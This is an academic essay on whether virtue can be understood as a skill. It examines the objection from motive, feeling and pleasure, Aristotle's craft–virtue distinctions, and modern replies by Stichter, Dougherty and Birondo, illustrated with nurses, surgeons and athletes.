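# Skill and virtue: whether right motive, right feeling and pleasure in acting well set them apart

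## What does virtue seem to demand that skill does not?

A virtue is a settled trait of character, such as honesty or courage, that shows in how a person chooses, acts and feels. A skill is a learned ability to bring about a certain kind of result reliably and flexibly. Someone who has memorised one sentence of Portuguese, for example, does not yet have the skill of speaking the language. Philosophers have compared virtue and skill since antiquity. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, finds the comparison in almost every ancient Greek philosopher who wrote about virtue, and notes parallels in ancient China and Rome. In Plato's *Gorgias*, one character teases Socrates for always talking about cobblers, cooks and doctors.

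Virtue and skill both involve practical knowledge, can be taught to some degree, and require practice. Skills are also more familiar than virtues. A skill account, meaning a theory on which virtue is a kind of skill or closely resembles one, therefore promises to explain something obscure in terms of something most people know first-hand. The persistent objection to such accounts concerns the motives and feelings of the person who acts.

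Suppose two nurses, Hilda and Joan, work on the same ward. Both find a vein at the first attempt, notice early when a patient is getting worse, and explain a diagnosis in words that a frightened person can follow. Their patients recover at the same rate. Hilda works this way because she cares what happens to her patients, while Joan does so because the hospital pays well and sacks careless nurses. Joan would leave tomorrow for a better-paid office job.

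The nurses differ in motive, meaning what actually moves a person to act, as opposed to a reason they merely have or give. Joan has the same reason as Hilda to answer a call bell, that someone is in pain, and she may well have given that reason at her job interview, but it is not what moves her to answer. They also differ in affect, which covers emotion, pleasure and pain. Hilda worries when a patient's temperature climbs and is glad when it falls, while Joan records both numbers on the chart. A colleague would rank them equal in skill but would call Hilda the compassionate one. Working for a wage, as Joan does, is not disgraceful, but even superb work done for that reason does not amount to compassion.

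### The motivation objection

The motivation objection turns this difference into an argument against treating virtue as a skill:

1. A person has a virtue only if they act well from the right motive, with the right emotions, and with pleasure in acting well.
2. Whatever skill one picks, a person can have it in full without the right motive, without the right emotions and without pleasure in exercising it.
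3. So if virtue were a skill, a person could have it in full without any of these.
4. By the first premise, nobody can.
5. Therefore virtue is not a skill.

The argument's second premise is about every skill, so a single skill that by its nature required a certain motive would count against it. The first premise combines three demands, but the objector needs only one of them to hold, provided that skill lacks it.

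Even the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who rejects the claim that virtues are skills, thinks virtue requires reliable success as well as a good motive. Stichter reports in *Virtues as Skills in Virtue Epistemology* that Zagzebski defines a virtue as a deep, acquired excellence that combines a characteristic motive to bring about some end with reliable success in bringing it about, and that she thinks virtuous people need skills to succeed. A nurse who loves the patients but keeps getting the dose wrong is not a model of virtue. Zagzebski still thinks the motive does more than effectiveness to make a virtue the virtue it is, whereas effectiveness does more to make a skill the skill it is.

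The demand for right motive gets most of the attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a person who deals honestly only because honesty is the best policy, or for fear of getting caught, does not have the virtue of honesty. They are not moved by the thought "that would be dishonest". Stohr (2018), in *Virtuous Motivation*, imagines four wealthy people who each write a cheque for the same amount to the same worthy charity. Minerva wants to help the people it serves. Albus wants to do the generous thing. Gilderoy wants to see his name on the published list of donors, and Petunia wants to spite her sister, who gave her the money to pay off a credit card. Philosophers argue about whether Minerva or Albus is closer to the ideal (Stohr thinks full virtue needs something of both), but hardly anyone would call Gilderoy or Petunia generous because of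 that cheque.

Right emotion is a separate demand from right motive. Stohr distinguishes the question of whether a virtuous act must have a certain aim from the question of whether a certain feeling must accompany it. The standard example comes from Michael Stocker, who described someone visiting a friend in hospital purely out of duty. The visitor's motive is moral and the friend gets the visit, yet many readers feel that something is missing. The relevant emotions also concern more than a person's own deeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, honest people dislike dishonesty in others, are not amused by certain stories of successful trickery, and are distressed when someone close to them cheats. Skill seems to require nothing like this, since a plumber who feels nothing at the sight of another plumber's leaking joint can still be excellent at plumbing.

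The last demand, pleasure in acting well, is the strangest to modern readers. Annas (2023) explains that in the Aristotelian tradition this is the pleasure of doing something without obstruction from any contrary wish, rather than a perceptible feeling that comes with the deed. The person Aristotle called enkratic, or continent, does the right thing but lacks this pleasure, because they have to overcome their own unwillingness. Stohr's example is a fifth donor, Cornelius, who writes the cheque because it is right but grumbles because he would rather spend the money on his holiday.

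Ranking someone who finds goodness easy above someone who struggles and succeeds can seem wrong, because many people admire the struggle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on the philosopher Philippa Foot, the ranking depends on what makes the act hard. If a very poor woman sees a stranger drop a full purse and gives it back, her poverty makes the act harder and her honesty more impressive. If the act is hard because someone wants to keep what belongs to other people, the struggle counts against them. Virtue also doesn't require people to be cheerful all the time. As Stohr points out, a man who has just learned that his child is dying may help a neighbour without any gladness, and he would be a worse man if he could simply put the grief aside.

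A person can meet some of these demands without meeting all of them. Cornelius has a respectable motive but no pleasure. Stocker's visitor might go to the hospital with no contrary wish and still lack warmth. A nurse might enjoy the work because it is absorbing and never think of the patients as people. So showing that skill can involve one of the three would not show that it can involve the other two.

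### Capacities, dispositions and the word "like"

Textbook versions of the objection often leave out emotion and pleasure and put the point about motive more abstractly, as the claim that skills are mere capacities while virtues are dispositions. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, calls this the most common objection to the idea that virtues are skills. A capacity here is what one can do if one tries, and a disposition is what one tends to do, trying included. Dougherty concedes that the nature of the distinction is controversial, but explains that calling someone skilled means they will do well if they have enough motivation, and leaves open whether they have any. Calling someone virtuous means that by and large they do act well, which implies that they have the motivation.

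A surgeon who retires does not immediately lose the skill of operating, and the hospital could still call on it in an emergency. But nobody could give up kind acts for good and remain a kind person.

The distinction between capacities and dispositions covers only part of the objection, though, because it concerns whether a person tries, not why. Joan turns up for every shift and does her best, so she has a disposition to nurse well and not just the capacity, but she is still not compassionate. The claim that virtues are dispositions therefore does not by itself settle the question of motive.

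It also matters which claim the objection is meant to defeat. Dougherty separates two positions, which he calls Virtue as Skill and Virtue as Like Skill. On the first, virtue resembles skill so closely that it is one. Scholars often attribute this view to the Socrates of Plato's early dialogues and to the Stoics, and Stichter defends a modern version. On the second, virtue resembles skill in instructive ways but is not itself a skill. Aristotle held this view, and Dougherty also finds it in Annas's book *Intelligent Virtue*, although he lists an earlier essay of hers under Virtue as Skill.

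The numbered argument counts only against the first position. Someone who holds that virtue is like a skill can accept the conclusion and keep comparing how people learn the two. But if motive defines a virtue more than effectiveness does, as Zagzebski thinks, the comparison helps explain how virtuous people get things done but not the most important part of virtue.

### Half-hearted tennis and half-hearted rescue

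The best-known modern form of the contrast comes from Gary Watson's essay *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), in a passage that both Stichter and Dougherty discuss. Watson wrote, "Not trying can be a failure of virtue but not of skill." He observed that indifference in a performance does not count against one's skill, whereas a half-hearted effort to save someone's life does count against one's character.

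Stichter treats the tennis half of the contrast as a problem about evidence. Suppose an expert player cannot be bothered today and plays at a middling level. A spectator cannot tell whether this is an expert or a merely competent player trying as hard as possible, and might reasonably guess wrong. But if the player plays properly tomorrow, today's match no longer counts as evidence of their level. A player's skill depends on what they can do when they play wholeheartedly, not on how often they feel like doing so.

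If a strong swimmer wades in after a drowning stranger, makes a few lazy strokes and turns back, a superb rescue the next day would prove that the swimmer can save people, but it would not make up for the first attempt. If anything, it would make that attempt look worse by removing the excuse of inability. Stichter makes the same point about kindness, saying that someone who sees a half-hearted attempt at it today is unlikely to change their opinion of the person after a wholehearted one tomorrow. Watson explains that judgements of character concern the will, by which he means a person's purposes, choices, cares and commitments, and that a half-hearted effort is direct evidence about those.

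Stichter, who thinks that a skill account can absorb the contrast if one judges the performer as well as the performance, sets Watson's example beside two others. Between them they make up the standard test cases:

1. The half-hearted performer, who could do well and does not bother, like Watson's tennis player.
2. The performer with another end, who does well and tries hard, but for the sake of something outside the activity.
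3. The performer who errs on purpose, like a chess master who throws a game and is no less skilled for it, whereas a person who is cruel on purpose is hardly the kinder for having meant it.

The second case, which the two nurses illustrate, sets effort aside. Stichter's own example is a surgeon who practises medicine to get rich. She can only get rich by being good at healing people, so during an operation she attends wholly to the patient, and a colleague who learned her ultimate aim would not revise their opinion of her expertise. If the same colleague learned that all her apparent kindnesses had a selfish purpose, they would stop calling her kind, however reliable the kindnesses had been. This is close to one of Aristotle's reasons for distinguishing virtue from skill, since he required the virtuous person to choose the act for its own sake.

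Horst (2023), in *Moral Worth and Skillful Action*, compares two people who perform well only to impress someone. Jenny plays flawless tournament chess to impress Magnus, and would stop bothering with good moves if he stopped watching. Benny has lately been doing the right thing very consistently to impress Lucy, who he believes admires morally right actions. If Lucy turned out to prefer wicked ones, moral considerations would no longer move him. Jenny deserves full credit for her chess, but most people feel that Benny deserves no moral credit.

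Horst argues that skilled people respond to what matters in their field only if they have some further motive for taking part, such as money, ambition or a wish to please, and any such motive will do. Virtuous people need no further motive; the fact that someone needs help is enough to move them. Horst adds that the difference is not one of reliability. A chess player who loved winning above everything might never pass up the best move, but their good play would still depend on the love of winning.

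### Judging people by what they do

Performance is most of what we can observe of another person, and it is nearly enough to judge their skill. A pianist who plays a difficult fugue at concert standard has shown that they can, because nobody does it by luck. We learn much less from a bad recital, since the pianist may have been tired or bored.

Evidence counts differently when we judge virtue rather than skill. One lazy rescue counts heavily against a person, while a long run of good deeds leaves their motives uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue because of a single act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing their reasons. But virtue comes in degrees and fairly good people have blind spots, so a single lapse lowers our estimate of a person's virtue without showing that they have none.

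For some purposes the motive makes no difference. Stichter, in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, describes a trader who treats people fairly only because fairness is good business, and notes that they are still treated fairly. A customer who wants an honest price today need not consider the trader's motive. But a customer deciding whether to leave their savings with the trader for ten years has reason to, because cheating may become profitable in that time.

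The hospital, too, gets the same care from both of its nurses as long as the wages are good and somebody checks the charts. Suppose it now has to choose one to work nights alone, with no one checking. The manager could read every chart from the past five years and find no difference between Hilda and Joan.

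## Why did Aristotle separate craft from virtue?

Five years of good charts would satisfy most hospitals that both women are competent nurses. Aristotle, who taught in Athens in the fourth century BC, thought that a record like this could not prove in the same way that a person is just or kind, because it leaves out the person's state of mind when acting. He makes the case in Book II, chapter 4 (II.4) of his *Nicomachean Ethics* (trans. W. D. Ross, 1999) and returns to it in Book VI, chapters 4 and 5. His word for skill, *technê*, covers medicine, shipbuilding and generalship as well as manual trades. Ross translates it as "art", but many other scholars prefer "craft".

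### The puzzle in II.4

Aristotle thinks that people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts, by practising. They become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just acts. But playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones, which is why pupils need a teacher.

Aristotle opens II.4 with an objection to the claim that people become just by doing just acts. Anyone who does such acts, the objector says, must already be just. The same is supposed to hold for the crafts, since anyone who writes what the rules of grammar require is already a grammarian, a person who knows how to read and write.

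Aristotle first denies that anyone who produces correct work in a craft already has that skill. A boy can write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone tells him what to write. He is a grammarian only when he writes correctly from his own knowledge of grammar. For the same reason, memorising one sentence of Portuguese does not make someone a grammarian.

That reply might have been enough, because a child can do a just act at her father's prompting just as a pupil can write a sentence at his teacher's. But Aristotle goes on to say that crafts and virtues differ. The products of crafts "have their goodness in themselves", so it is enough that they turn out a certain way. If a pair of shoes fits and lasts ten years, they are good shoes, whoever made them and for whatever reason. An act can have everything that justice asks of it, and the person may still not have done it justly. For that,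 the person must meet three conditions:

1. They know what they are doing.
2. They choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
3. They act from a firm and unchangeable character.

Requiring knowledge rules out accidents. A diner who leaves a fifty-pound note in the belief that it is a ten has not been generous.

The condition about choice asks for more than it seems to, because in Book VI Aristotle calls choice "deliberate desire" and says that a good choice needs both true reasoning and right desire. A person must work out that this is the thing to do and also want to do it. Joan, who answers the call bell for her wages, does choose to answer it, but not for its own sake. (Elsewhere Aristotle says that virtuous people act for the sake of the noble, which may or may not come to the same thing.)

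The condition of a firm character excludes acts done from a passing kind impulse. The English version at Contextus' *Nicomachean Ethics.2.4* translates this as "a fixed and permanent disposition of character". Pleasure is not among the conditions, although Aristotle treats it in the previous chapter as a sign of a person's character.

### Why knowledge counts for little

According to Aristotle, a craft requires only the knowledge. For virtue, knowledge has "little or no weight", while the other two conditions count for everything. This is odd, because he also thought that nobody could be fully virtuous without practical wisdom (*phronêsis*), which is good judgment about which ends are worth pursuing and what they require in a particular situation.

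At the end of the chapter, Aristotle complains that most people take refuge in theory and expect philosophy to make them good, like patients who listen attentively to the doctor and then do nothing the doctor ordered. So the knowledge that he says counts for little is probably the kind a person can pick up by listening. Practical wisdom comes from experience and includes knowledge of particular cases. In VI.7 he says that a man who knows that light meat is digestible, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than a man who knows that chicken is wholesome.

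People can also have knowledge and not act on it. Watson's half-hearted tennis player is still skilled, but knowing exactly what he owes, and to whom, does not make a debtor more just if he keeps the money.

A defender of skill accounts could reply that Aristotle makes craft sound too easy. By his own account, nobody becomes a builder by attending lectures on building. The "bare knowledge" that makes someone a builder must therefore include what builders learn by hand and eye on site. If so, craft and virtue both need long practice, but in virtue that practice must produce a settled way of choosing as well as a reliable ability.

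### How a learner can do just acts

Aristotle says an act is just if it is the kind of act a just person would do, but to be just, a person must also do such acts in the way just people do. A girl whose mother tells her to share out the sweets can divide them exactly as a fair-minded adult would, but do it because her mother is watching.

Scholars disagree about whether a learner's acts can be just in the full sense. Some think Aristotle calls them just only in a minimal or borrowed sense, because a fully just act must come from a just character. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, rejects this "deflationary" reading. She asks why Aristotle would distinguish a grammatical sentence from writing grammatically if he meant to give up the same distinction for virtue a few lines later. She also finds the distinction in VI.12, where Aristotle separates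 doing just acts from doing them in the state of a just person. On her reading, when Aristotle says that just acts are those a just person would do, he is explaining how to recognise such acts, not defining them.

Hirji's reading implies that a bad person can do a truly just act, which some people will dislike. Her example is an unjust man who distributes resources exactly according to what people are owed, in order to win favour with those in power. She considers requiring at least some minimal appreciation of the act's goodness, but she is inclined to accept the implication as it stands. This seems right as a matter of ordinary speech, since the people who got their fair share would hardly deny that he had treated them justly.

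In *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation* (2021), Margaret Hampson argues that Aristotle's aim is to show why people need practice to become virtuous. On her reading, his opponent assumes there is nothing more to virtue than doing virtuous acts. If that were true, practice would be pointless, because the first just act would make a person just. She thinks most scholars have mistaken the puzzle, since they take Aristotle to be explaining how a learner could do virtuous acts before having the virtue.

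Either way, the girl has to get from dividing the sweets under supervision to caring about fairness. Repetition alone doesn't seem enough, because people can do a thing a thousand times and come to hate it. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, says that the beginner's practice is meant to make her someone who meets the three conditions. Someone may tell her that fair acts are noble, and she may believe it, but she has not learned it for herself until she loves such acts for being noble and so enjoys doing them.

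Scholars also dispute how much of the right motive a learner needs at the start. Marta Jimenez, as Hirji reports, holds that a learner can act with much of the same motivation as a virtuous person. Hampson replies to views of this kind in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, arguing that learners don't need virtuous motives to acquire virtue. On Hampson's account, doing virtuous acts lets them discover something and can change what motivates them.

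### Good acts out of character

In *Aristotle contra Plato on the Voluntariness of Vice*, Rachana Kamtekar (2019) connects the learner's position with whether people are responsible for their characters. Kamtekar argues that Aristotle was answering Plato's view that vice deserves pity instead of blame, because nobody wishes for what is bad for them. Plato classified actions by the character behind them. Aristotle instead distinguished doing actions of a certain type from having a character of that type, which Kamtekar thinks allowed him to show how a character, good or bad, can be voluntary. The girl who divides the sweets does a fair act before she has a fair character, and the character she ends up with depends partly on acts like that one.

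In her 2025 paper, "Aristotle on Learning by Doing Voluntary Actions", Kamtekar claims that Aristotle deliberately put his account of voluntariness after his discussion of learning. The journal that published the paper, the Australasian Philosophical Review, invited commentaries from Hirji, Hampson, Jimenez, Patricia Marechal and the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, according to its *Call for Proposals for Open Peer Commentaries*. In his reply, *Virtue, habituation, and voluntariness* (2026), Crisp questions Kamtekar's claim and doubts that Aristotle is as far from Plato as she suggests. He also criticises her interpretation of learning by doing because it leaves no room for virtuous acts that people do out of character.

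Suppose a miser pays a stranger's fare home. He isn't practising to become generous, and he isn't already generous. A theory that covers only learners and the fully virtuous doesn't account for his act. Crisp's objection is serious if Kamtekar means to cover every virtuous act by a person who lacks the virtue. It matters less if she means only to explain how people acquire virtues, since such an account need not cover every good act.

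Aristotle's conditions in II.4 concern whether someone acts generously, and they seem to allow that a miser can do a generous thing. Hirji, following Jimenez, notes that Aristotle draws the parallel distinction for bad conduct in Book V, where a person can do something unjust without being unjust.

The miser also shows a difference between craft and virtue that is hard to see in the grammar example. An unskilled person who produces something good usually does so by luck or with help, as the boy did with his sentence. The miser meant to pay the fare and paid it himself, needing neither luck nor help because most generous acts take no unusual ability. Until then, he had lacked only the wish to act generously.

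### Making and acting well

In Book VI Aristotle separates craft from virtue in another way, by distinguishing making from acting. Craft, he says in VI.4, is a reasoned state concerned with making, that is, with bringing into being something that might or might not have existed and whose origin is in the maker. His example is architecture. In VI.5 he explains that making and acting differ because making has an end other than itself, whereas "good action itself is its end". A builder's work is finished and has served its purpose once the house stands, whereas an honest answer has no such product.

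The chapter is strictly about practical wisdom, which Aristotle classes as a virtue of the intellect, and he concludes that it is "a virtue and not an art". But he extends one of his supporting points to the virtues in general. In a craft, the person who errs willingly is better than the one who errs by mistake, while in practical wisdom and the virtues the person who errs willingly is worse. The comparison between the chess master who throws a game and the person who is cruel on purpose comes from this point.

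Music and dance are a problem for the distinction between making and acting. When a dancer stops, no product remains, as a house does when a builder finishes. Aristotle knows this, since he begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that some ends are activities and others are products apart from the activities, and in I.7 he says that the function of a lyre-player is to play the lyre. The *Magna Moralia*, an ethical treatise attributed to him that may be by a follower, even uses lyre-playing as its example of doing as opposed to making. Yet in II.1 and II.4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats music as a craft like any other. If every craft is a matter of making, and making always has an end apart from itself, then lyre-playing is not a craft.

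One could defend the distinction by counting the performance as the product. Orchestras often hold auditions behind a screen, and the judges can rank the players without knowing who they are or why they want the job. Because people can assess the playing without assessing the player's motives, it has its goodness in itself in the sense that II.4 requires. But the performance is not a further end beyond the playing, so VI.5 no longer separates craft from virtue. That leaves only the distinction in II.4, and on Hirji's reading people can also judge just acts apart from the agent's motives.

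### The rescuer and the child

Many virtuous acts also fit poorly into Aristotle's distinction between making and action, because they aim at results. J. L. Ackrill raised this problem in "Aristotle on Action" (1978) with the example of a just man who pays off a debt by mending a neighbour's fence. Mending the fence is a clear case of making, since it produces a mended fence, but it is also the just act. So the same behaviour seems both to have an end beyond itself and to be its own end. In *Planners, Deciders, Performers*, Jansen (2003) counts Ackrill among those who think Aristotle's account of action is seriously inconsistent, and contrasts him with David Charles.

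The difficulty is clear in the case of a woman who dives into a river after a drowning child. If she dives because she wants the child out of the water, the dive looks like a means, as stitching leather is a means to making a shoe. If she dives in order to perform a fine rescue, she seems to be using the child.

Hirji points out that Aristotle calls noble acts worth choosing for their own sake in X.6, but says in X.7 that practical actions, unlike contemplation, get people something beyond the action. Both claims have a basis in his account of virtue. He thinks virtuous activity is part of the virtuous person's own happiness, so it has to be an end. But nobody would go into battle for its own sake, and Aristotle describes generosity and courage largely through the good they do for others.

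Terence Irwin and Jennifer Whiting reply that one performance can be a making because of some of its properties and an acting because of others. This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how the two sides fit together in the mind of the person who dives. Hirji reports a further suggestion of Whiting's that helps with this. Choosing a virtuous act for its own sake means choosing it for the features that make it the kind of act it is, including the good it is meant to do. Similarly, loving a friend for herself means loving her for what she is like. So wanting the child to be safe is part of choosing the rescue for its own sake, while wanting a reward from the parents is not.

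Hirji accepts much of this and adds a distinction between the virtuous act and acting virtuously. The dive is a virtuous act because it aims at the child's safety. Acting virtuously means performing that act as an exercise of one's virtuous character, and it is an end because it is an excellent use of the human capacity for practical reason. The woman can't have this end without also having the child's safety as an end. If she treated the child as an opportunity to flourish, she would misunderstand why the rescue was worth doing, and so would not be acting virtuously. Hirji's own example is building a house for a person in need, which is useful because a house is also the standard product of a craft. This builder is moved by the fact that someone deserving can get a home.

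This is a good answer to the charge that Aristotle contradicts himself, and probably the best way to make the passages consistent. Whether it separates virtue from craft is less clear. Hirji holds that a craft is for the sake of its product, and that exercising it has value because the product does. That is plausible for making shoes, but many people value playing chess or the cello well more than anything the playing produces. A rescuer who fails to reach the child may still have acted well, but this doesn't separate virtue from craft either, because a surgeon can do everything right and lose the patient.

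### How much of this counts against a skill account

Dougherty lists four objections to the idea that virtue is a skill, all of which go back to Aristotle. They concern firm character, deliberate mistakes, the need for practical wisdom, and the difference between acting and producing. Dougherty attributes another objection, that skill is a mere capacity, to more recent philosophers.

Aristotle's argument about production is his weakest against a modern account of virtue as skill. Russell (2023) explains that Aristotle denied that virtues are skills because he thought skills are concerned with making things, which people can assess independently of how they came about. Anyone who counts tennis or conversation as a skill has already dropped the assumption that skills must make something. Russell adds that comparing virtue to skill still suits Aristotle, for whom virtue is about doing well at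 living one's life.

In II.4 Aristotle also compares a product with a person, contrasting the shoe, which is good whoever made it, with the just person, who must be in a certain state. It would be fairer to compare the shoe with the just act, or the shoemaker with the just person. On Hirji's reading, the shoe and the just act are alike, since each has its character whoever is responsible for it. The shoemaker and the just person are also alike up to a point, because Aristotle has just said, using the example of the grammarian, that a craftsman must work from something he has in himself.

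Firmness doesn't do much to distinguish virtue from skill either, since a cellist who plays well for only one week a year is hardly skilled. Aristotle does say in VI.5 that people can forget a state that consists only of reasoning but cannot forget practical wisdom. That would make virtue more durable than skill, but it is hard to see why virtue couldn't still be an unusually durable skill.

Deliberate mistakes do distinguish craft from virtue, in music as much as in chess, but they count against a person's virtue because they show what the person chose. This objection therefore depends on the condition about choice, which is what remains of Aristotle's case once his claims about products are dropped. He doesn't argue that craft lacks this condition. He only states that the conditions other than knowledge "are not reckoned in" for the crafts. He also doesn't consider whether virtue might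 be a special skill that includes the right choices, a possibility that a modern skill account needs. Nor does II.4 support every part of the motivation objection, because Aristotle requires a motive there but doesn't mention emotion.

Aristotle's claim is hard to deny for most crafts, though. Wanting to get rich does not make Stichter's surgeon any worse at operating.

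## Can a skill account include the right motives?

A defender of skill accounts can grant that greed doesn't affect the surgeon's technique. But few people would call her a good doctor if all they knew was that she operates superbly, so the defender may hope to make motive part of skill or connect it to skill. We can test such a proposal on two of the standard cases, the half-hearted performer and the surgeon who operates for the money. A proposal that handles only the half-hearted performer shows only that skill involves effort, and Joan already makes an effort on every shift.

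### Ten years of practice

Stichter starts from psychological research on how people become experts. Expertise in any field is commonly estimated to take ten years or 10,000 hours of experience. Experience alone is not enough, because people tend to reach an acceptable standard and stay there, finding the work easier without doing it any better. Those who keep improving do what psychologists call deliberate practice. They pick a particular weakness, set a target beyond their current ability, watch for their own mistakes, because a coach will not always be there to point them out, and choose a new target once they reach the old one. Experts who stop practising get worse. Nobody keeps this up for ten years without a strong wish to perform well, so Stichter concludes that skill is not a capacity that a person could have regardless of motivation.

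People sometimes get things without effort that usually take dedication, and Stichter mentions those who inherit a fortune or stay thin this way. Even gifted people do not acquire expertise without effort.

Dougherty answers that this confuses what people need to acquire or keep a skill with what belongs to the skill itself. Suppose a concert pianist wakes up on Monday no longer caring about the piano. She needed years of devotion to become this good, and if she never practises again, her playing will be worse by the summer. But on Monday she can play as well as she could on Sunday. She has the full skill without the motivation, which is all that the second premise of the motivation objection requires. Stichter allows something close to this, since he says that an expert can sometimes choose not to try, and starts to lose the expertise only by doing so too often.

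Dougherty makes the same criticism of Annas, who argues in *Intelligent Virtue* that virtue resembles skills that involve a "drive to aspire". This is a wish to understand why one does things a certain way, to direct oneself instead of copying a teacher, and to keep improving. Annas thinks that building, tennis and playing the piano call for this drive, but tying shoelaces does not. Dougherty accepts that learners need it, but he thinks it makes perfect sense to say that someone is the best builder in the world and no longer wants to get better. He adds that drives belong to people, not to skills. We may reasonably expect doctors to go on improving at medicine, but not accountants who happen to know some.

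One might doubt that virtue requires the wish to improve, because a perfectly virtuous person would have nothing left to aspire to. Stichter replies that such a person may not realise that she is perfect. Becoming virtuous probably also requires learning to avoid thoughts like "I have no need of improvement".

None of this answers the surgeon example. The research indicates that future experts must want something badly enough to keep practising, but a surgeon need not be motivated by her patients' health. Wanting a large house by the sea could get someone through ten years of surgical training.

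### Judging the performer

Watson himself provides the basis for a better argument. He says that a feeble effort on the tennis court might still count against him as a tennis player, because a good tennis player has both skill and a commitment to the game and its "distinctive demands". Stichter proposes that we judge performers in this way, as well as judging their performances. An emergency doctor who leaves a patient untreated because she doesn't feel like working is a bad doctor, even if she could have treated the patient well. A chess player who blunders while trying to win shows more commitment to chess than a master who loses on purpose. A doctor who recommends expensive operations that her patients don't need is a bad doctor, even if she performs them all expertly.

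Unlike Stichter's original surgeon, who could get rich only by healing people, the doctor in the last example cheats her patients. We condemn her for that, whatever she wanted the money for. Suppose instead that the original surgeon never recommends a needless operation because she calculates that a spotless reputation will earn her more over her career. It is hard to name a demand of medicine that she fails to meet. Perhaps medicine also demands that doctors care about patients for their own sake, but this would need an argument that doesn't rest on her skill alone.

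Dougherty's more general objection is that being open to judgment for one's commitment is different from being committed. Voters can judge a mayor's honesty, but that does not make the mayor honest. A tennis player who lacks commitment to tennis can still be skilled at it, whereas someone who lacks commitment to honesty is not honest. Stichter would have to show that skilled people are committed simply because they are skilled, but his examples show only that we sometimes expect commitment from them.

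Dougherty also doubts that having a skill is enough to make this expectation apply to someone. Nobody criticises a retired doctor for seeing no patients, even if she has kept all her medical skill. The emergency doctor deserves criticism because she is a practising doctor with patients in front of her.

### Good doctors and good tennis players

The retired doctor leads Dougherty to his own account, which compares the virtuous person with someone who does well in a role that takes skill. For him, a role is a position in a field of activity that gives its occupant a continuing task. It need not be a job, so "tennis player" counts along with "cobbler" and "doctor". A good occupant has the skill and reliably carries out the task. In some roles, the best occupants also care about the activity for its own sake. People who are merely good at tennis might play for exercise or to please a friend,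 whereas a committed tennis player can play because tennis is what she does.

Dougherty asks readers to imagine Serena Williams winning Wimbledon and then telling an interviewer that she didn't care about tennis and had played only for the prize money. He thinks this would lower her standing as a tennis player, and that someone who played equally well out of devotion to the game would be a better player. A fan might well disagree, since "the best tennis player in the world" normally means the one who beats all the others.

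Art is a better example for his argument. In Irving Stone's novel about Vincent van Gogh, the painter goes hungry so that he can pay models. When his cousin mocks him, saying he is no real artist because he cannot sell his work, van Gogh replies that by calling himself an artist he means only that he is striving with all his heart. This devotion seems to be part of what is good about him as an artist.

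Dougherty's account can handle both test cases. The half-hearted doctor fails at her task. The surgeon carries hers out, but she values medicine only for the income, so she falls short of the ideal doctor even if a devoted colleague would have made all the same decisions. But Dougherty says that a husband who treats his partner well for an ulterior reason is still better than one who deliberately treats his partner badly.

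The account also answers an objection that Dougherty finds in Zagzebski, that the opposite of virtue is vice, whereas the opposite of skill is only lack of skill. A plumber who knows no medicine is not a bad doctor, but bad doctors do exist. Some violate the standards of medicine, and others, Dougherty says, follow them for the wrong reasons. Calling this second group bad doctors sounds rather harsher than his verdict on the husband.

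The account implies that virtue is not a skill. A surgeon can have her skill without any particular motive, and only her role requires one. Dougherty accepts this. He thinks being virtuous is like being a good doctor, except that the role is that of a human being and the activity is living. Virtuous people have a "skill at living" and are committed to living well for its own sake.

Even a skill at living may be unattainable. Shepherd, in *Practical structure and moral skill*, argues that no human being has a general capacity for moral excellence across a domain as wide as living. People can have narrower moral skills, but these are prone to error, partly because moral considerations cut across social and institutional boundaries. For example, a nurse who is good at comforting frightened patients may be bad at comforting her own son.

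Devotion to a role also seems to be the wrong motive for some virtues. Imagine a third nurse on the ward, who answers call bells because she is a nurse and this is what nurses do. She would not leave nursing for a better-paid office job. On Dougherty's account she is a good nurse, and that is probably right. But if patients interest her mainly as chances to nurse well, she is no more compassionate than Joan, because her concern is for nursing itself and not, like Hilda's, for the man who rang the bell.

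### Expertise with the motive built in

Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, argues that skill itself can include motive. Watson remarks that "good tennis player" works rather like "good human being", and Birondo asks why it should be only "rather like". Aristotle thought that the good of anything with a function, whether a lyre-player or a human being, lies in performing that function well. So being a good tennis player should mean performing well as a tennis player, and therefore being an expert at tennis in the full sense. Birondo calls the mere ability "anemic" skill and holds that full expertise adds a practical intelligence specific to the field, which brings with it motives and other inner states, much as practical wisdom does for virtue.

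The half-hearted performer then lacks full expertise. Birondo imagines a surgeon who makes only feeble attempts at routine life-saving operations and says, truthfully, that she could do them if she really wanted to. She sounds like a man who says he could be faithful to his wife if he really wanted to. Birondo treats deliberate mistakes in the same way. If a prosecutor's errors cause a mistrial that frees a war criminal, learning that she made them on purpose does not restore anyone's confidence in her as a prosecutor. At least for crafts on which other people's lives depend, this is a good reply to Aristotle's claim that someone who errs willingly in a craft is better at it than someone who errs unwillingly.

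Birondo illustrates the motive of money with an apparently true story about a centre in the NBA, the American professional basketball league. Before the last game of the season, an assistant coach told the player that his contract included a $50,000 bonus if his rebounds (balls recovered after a missed shot) reached a certain number for the year. He needed 18 more and had been averaging 8.6 a game. By half-time he had 18. Birondo admits he doesn't have the exact figures. He thinks the monetary motive counts against the player's expertise.

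The story is damning, though, because a player who could get 18 rebounds in half a game had apparently been coasting for months. If he instead got 18 rebounds in every game because his contract paid a bonus for every game, his teammates might find him mercenary, but they would surely call him a superb rebounder. So the story illustrates half-heartedness and is a poor example of money spoiling a skill. The surgeon who operates to get rich is like the player with the bonus.

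Birondo also warns that outside incentives can corrupt expertise, and quotes the philosophers Oakley and Cocking, who hold that the guiding ideal of medicine is health. They say that if a doctor's overriding ideal became efficiency, there would be a real question whether that doctor was still practising medicine. This worry is sensible in a hospital, because a doctor who wants money above everything will sooner or later face a patient whose interests conflict with making it. But the worry is about what greed may lead her to do, and until such a conflict arises she uses her skills as a devoted doctor would.

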